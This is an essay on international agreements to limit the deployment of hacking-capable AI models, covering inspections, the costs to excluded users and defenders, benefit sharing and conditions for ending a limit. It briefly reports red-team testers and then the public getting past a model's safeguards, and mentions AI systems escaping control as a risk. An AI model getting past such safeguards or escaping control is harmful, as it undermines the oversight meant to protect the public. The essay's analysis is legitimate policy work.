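Suppose the United States and China have agreed to ban the use of certain hacking models and adopted the procedures in the MIRI draft. Chinese intelligence then finds signs that an American agency is running one of these models in a government data centre. The data centre uses more power than its declared work should need, and someone has broken into several Chinese networks with unusual skill. The countries' roles could also be reversed.

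Chinese officials might decide to wait before making a formal complaint. The intrusions don't prove which model was responsible, and the power readings could have an innocent explanation. The best evidence may come from an informant whom a complaint would expose.

If they do complain, the United States has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. It replies that the building does classified work unrelated to AI. That might be true, but China has no way to tell. It can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site.

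The process would most likely stop at the challenge inspection, because the council must approve one by consensus and any member, including the United States, could block it. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to block it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a government that requests an inspection can expect a request in return.

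If the United States agrees to an inspection to protect its reputation, it must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and both countries must have approved the members of the team. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. These precautions work much better for chips than for software, which the operator can shut down before anyone arrives.

Inspectors inside a data centre can easily count the chips, but they can find out which model was running last week only if sensors or secure records were already in place. The draft allows lighter checks and less physical access at sites with national security secrets, so inspectors may have the least evidence about government data centres. They might report only that a site's power use remains unexplained.

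Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an unclear finding in steps. The verifier could ask more questions, investigate further, demand closer monitoring of the site, ask for a temporary pause, and finally impose a partial penalty. The United States might accept the monitoring. A penalty would require the council to rule that the United States had broken the agreement, and the United States could block that ruling too.

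Negotiators could remove one of these obstacles by giving each side a quota of inspections that need no vote. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each country up to 18 a year. China could then send inspectors without American consent to each visit. But if they found the model, China would still have to choose between tolerating it, imposing trade measures that would also hurt Chinese companies, and lifting its own restrictions.

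## Who bears the cost of a limit, and when it should end

A limit on deployment keeps useful tools from people who had no part in negotiating it, such as patients, small companies, and security teams in countries without a frontier developer. If the parties never agree on when the limit should end, these people may still be denied the tools after the danger has passed.

### Benefits that people go without

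A model that can hack into a bank may also be good at designing drugs, and it could raise incomes. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and that, at the current pace of decline, 590 million still will in 2030. If better AI could speed up that decline, a limit on deploying it would keep some people poor for longer.

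The size of the loss is very uncertain. Dennis and colleagues think AI will almost certainly raise economic growth, but some of the economists they cite expect a modest effect, while others want governments to prepare for sweeping automation within a decade. Even a well-documented loss is hard to measure. The American order of June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 away from every user for almost three weeks, but many could do the same work with a competitor's model. To estimate their loss, one would have to compare what they achieved with Fable 5 to what they achieved with the best substitute. An international limit could cause a larger loss per week, because it might remove the substitutes as well.

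Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much benefit it delays and how much it lowers the chance of disaster. As a rough example, suppose a restricted model would bring benefits worth $200 billion a year, and a limit delays them by two years, at a cost of $400 billion. If the disaster it guards against would cost $10 trillion, the limit is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 4 percentage points. If the limit delayed only a tenth of the benefits, the threshold would be 0.4 points.

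The best reply to the objection is therefore to restrict as little as possible. A rule against selling hacking functions can still let chemists use the same model. Even a narrow rule has drawbacks, though. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, also block many harmless requests. Lifting a limit later also doesn't help patients who died while it was delaying a treatment.

### Defenders who have to wait

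A hospital's security team needs the strongest model before attackers have one like it. In April 2026, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Claude Mythos Preview. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil* reported that, according to the Dutch agency's spokesman, the real impact of the flaws Mythos had found was hard to verify without technical details. Yoshua Bengio was deeply concerned that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks.

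After weeks of talks with the European Commission, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Kauno diena's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* reports that the two sides still had to settle the terms, including how much access Anthropic would get to the EU's systems. The June order then cut ENISA off, while some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept their preview access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). When the US government relented, Mythos 5 went first to more than 100 organisations in the United States (The Business Times, 2026, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*).

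ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of negotiations. If open-weight models match a closed one after four to seven months, as the AI Security Institute's tests suggest, a three-month wait takes up two-fifths to three-quarters of the time defenders have to prepare.

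The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". The researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build its own models because the United States can shut off American ones at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should secure access to American models through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats.

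Britain had much better access, but in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. British officials played down the effect, and the institute's director noted that it had tested OpenAI's Astra before release. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites reports in The Telegraph that the White House changed its mind in October. The June order had also shut out Australia's security agencies. US Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan said the administration should not have withheld Mythos from its closest intelligence partners, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI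 Access for Australia*.

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that an American official defended the September request by saying the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Wider access increases the risk of a leak, and outsiders got into Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it. But the policy leaves a Dutch hospital exposed longer than an American one.

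These complaints are about restrictions that one company and one government imposed alone. A shared limit could do better by giving every party's defenders access on the same day. But a tool for finding flaws is just as useful to attackers. If China joined, negotiators would have to decide whether its security agencies counted as defenders, and the United States seems very unlikely to agree that they did.

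### Whoever is ahead stays ahead

Dennis and colleagues warn that states with the leading models could use them to extract concessions from others, as states that control oil can. A limit could make this worse by turning a temporary lead into a legal privilege. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that publishing weights has the opposite effect, since it helps new companies compete and lets people in developing regions study and adapt the strongest models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) favours restricting access but acknowledges that doing so concentrates capability in fewer hands.

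But power may also concentrate even if deployment isn't limited. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that the value of AI-driven science will go to a few rich companies and technologically dominant states if governments leave it to the market or base decisions on national security. Most countries already can't afford to train a frontier model.

A limit on deployment also costs the leaders most at first, because it keeps their models off the market and gives competitors time to catch up. This is a good argument for a limit of a year or two, but a much weaker one for a permanent limit. Under a permanent limit, competitors who caught up couldn't sell their models either, and the leaders would keep the customers and contracts they had won earlier.

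### The developer's own use

A company barred from selling a model can still use it to write software, do research and build the next model. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, if a developer worked in private for two years while the public kept the same model, it could match that model with a ninth of the compute it originally took, or use the same amount to build something much stronger.

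Governments may want a private lead too. In February 2026, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. The company had asked to exclude two uses of its models, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. One court has since blocked one such designation, and a different court has upheld another. A limit only on public release would have allowed both uses that Anthropic refused.

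The limit could also cover internal use. OpenAI's pause on internal work with Astra suggests that a company can comply with such a limit, at least for a while. Other states would struggle to verify compliance, though outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes would help. Negotiators should probably accept some weakness in verification, since a rule on sales alone would give the holders sole use of a capability that everyone else had agreed to go without.

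### Sharing the benefits

Most of the proposed remedies offer something to the states that go without. Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. They describe three ways to do it, which would affect a limit differently:

| What states share | Examples | Effect on a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Chips, data, training for engineers | Could help a state become a new holder of the capability |
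| Access | Applications, connections to a company's model, open models | Leaves control with the holder, unless the weights are public |
| Money | Cash, shares in AI companies, a development fund | Spreads no dangerous capability directly, but leaves the recipient dependent on foreign models |

States that most want independence would prefer to receive resources. These are also the riskiest thing to share, because each new holder could break the limit. Dennis and colleagues also cite models of competition in which sharing technology makes a race more likely, because a country that was too far behind to compete now has a chance of winning.

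The leading states could make these benefits conditional on following safety rules, so that a state would lose something by staying outside the agreement. But this also lets a powerful state bully a weak one. A leading state could also break its promise once the recipient relied on it, leaving the recipient worse off than if it had never accepted. Under the Kyoto Protocol, many projects that transferred clean technology to poorer countries came with restrictive patent and licence terms, which made it hard for the recipients to adapt the technology.

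Sharing access to AI may sometimes be unnecessary, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries by January 2025. This argument is weaker for the strongest models, and for people without a computer or a reliable internet connection. Governments have so far promised little money. The American-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million, about 14 cents for each person in extreme poverty.

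Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, propose combining payments and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also favours controlled transfers of compute, data and algorithms. It cites the climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich states have heavier duties. In an AI agreement, the United States and China could pay for inspections and for other countries' defensive tools. But the parties could not exempt poorer states from a promise not to publish model weights, because a single exempt developer could end the limit for everyone by publishing its own.

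### Vetted users and shared laboratories

Vetting is meant to get a restricted capability to the people who need it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* proposes three tiers, with broad access where the risk is low and a controlled top tier open to approved researchers and auditors. Regulators would assign each system to a tier according to its declared use and demonstrated safety.

Permission alone may not be enough. Some countries can legally buy morphine but have almost none. An agreement could set a deadline for answering each application and let applicants appeal to a body outside the holder's country. With a 30-day deadline, ENISA would not have spent five months negotiating.

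Governments could also pool their resources in a joint research laboratory. Proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would offer states a place in such a laboratory to attract them to a treaty. Members without a frontier company would then share in the results and have some say in the work. Finke warns that such a project could become powerful compared with any single state, which may be why few governments would want to create it. Governments would also have to agree on which country hosts it.

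Countries can work together without putting everything in one place. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes AI agents from two countries developing a vaccine without exchanging sensitive genetic data. They could use federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model while each keeps its own data, and secure multiparty computation, in which the parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their figures. These methods would suit medical research better than cyber defence, where the model itself is the danger.

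### The nuclear bargain

Dennis and colleagues suggest a "Grand Bargain" for AI, modelled on the American Atoms for Peace programme, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned that idea into law. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, and the other members promised never to acquire any. In return, the treaty recognised every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, called for help in developing it, and committed all members to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament.

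Many states without nuclear weapons complain that the five have not kept the last promise. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, sued Britain and other nuclear powers at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate. The court dismissed the cases that reached it and did not decide whether the complaint was justified. Out of frustration with the nuclear powers, other governments also wrote a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has any.

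The nuclear powers can point out that the world has about 12,000 warheads, down from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, has expired. The complaint is fair at least in that the promise to negotiate had no deadline. The states without weapons also gave up their best means of pressing for one in 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended its original 25-year term indefinitely. After that, the nuclear powers no longer needed anyone's consent to renew it.

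An AI limit could avoid that mistake by expiring unless its members renewed it. Before each renewal, a state without the capability could ask whether it had received the access, money or technology it was promised.

### Conditions for lifting a limit

Finke's study concerns a cap on training compute, but much of it applies to deployment. He examined arms control and environmental treaties and found none that defined success and ended the whole treaty once it was achieved. Most only set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

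He calls an event that loosens the limit a relaxation condition and proposes four tests for a good one, which he ranks in this order:

1. Accuracy: the condition should track the real danger, even when companies that want to sell more try to satisfy it on paper.
2. Sovereignty: a state should be able to leave if its view of the risks changes.
3. Verifiability: all parties should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
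4. Precedent: similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke rates seven options against these tests:

| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
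| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness (safety research and society's ability to cope with AI) scores high on accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Finke considers a council of experts but expects governments to disagree with the council about which risks matter and how cautious to be.

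An absence of incidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. It would be even weaker evidence that a deployment limit can safely end, because a hacking model that only 50 organisations may use will probably cause few accidents whether or not it is safe to release.

Finke therefore recommends combining a five-year agreement with conditions for relaxing the limit, which a new organisation would propose during that time. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and they would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

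This gives governments time to learn before they commit to a test. It also rewards obstruction, because a state that wants the limit to end can refuse every proposed condition and then refuse the extension.

### If safety research succeeds early

Suppose the parties ban public sales of a hacking model for five years, and after 18 months its developer announces safeguards that no tester has gotten past. The developer would profit from a quick release, so the other parties should be suspicious. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected system. They often got harmful answers, but none succeeded on all ten test tasks. When the researchers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

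The new organisation might still be drafting its conditions at this point. The parties could lift the limit anyway if they all agreed, as treaty law allows. But a state whose companies were behind might prefer to wait, and its refusal could delay everyone else by another three and a half years. At $200 billion a year, the delay would cost $700 billion. Finke suggests that the agreement could let a chosen group of members decide instead of requiring unanimity, though the states left out would have good reason to object.

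A deployment limit makes a compromise easier, because the parties can loosen it in steps. They might allow the developer 2,000 customers, then 20,000, and stop if the safeguards fail. They should leave the publication of weights until last, because it is the one step they cannot reverse.

### If a non-party catches up

Finke bases his four-month notice period on the case where a company in a state outside the agreement starts building a data centre large enough for it to match the members' models. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began would be free of the agreement by the time it finished. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, so the member would remain bound for another eight months.

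A right to withdraw can lead to disputes about what counts as extraordinary. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing American hostility, and many members still don't recognise its departure. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and "rogue" states. A government tired of an AI limit could use a newcomer's modest progress as an excuse to withdraw. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

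Four months may be too long for a deployment limit. An outsider could publish the weights of a matching model without warning, and attackers could then use it while the members' companies were still forbidden to sell theirs to ordinary defenders. Withdrawal would also free a member to release everything the agreement covered, including capabilities the outsider didn't have.

If an outsider made a restricted capability freely available by releasing a model, the parties could suspend the limit for that capability alone. The Biden administration's abandoned export rule had a similar exemption. A technical body would have to decide within days whether the outsider's model was equivalent to the restricted ones, and members would need some protection against a government that secretly helped an outsider to publish. The rest of the limit could stay in force while members tried to persuade the outsider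 to join.
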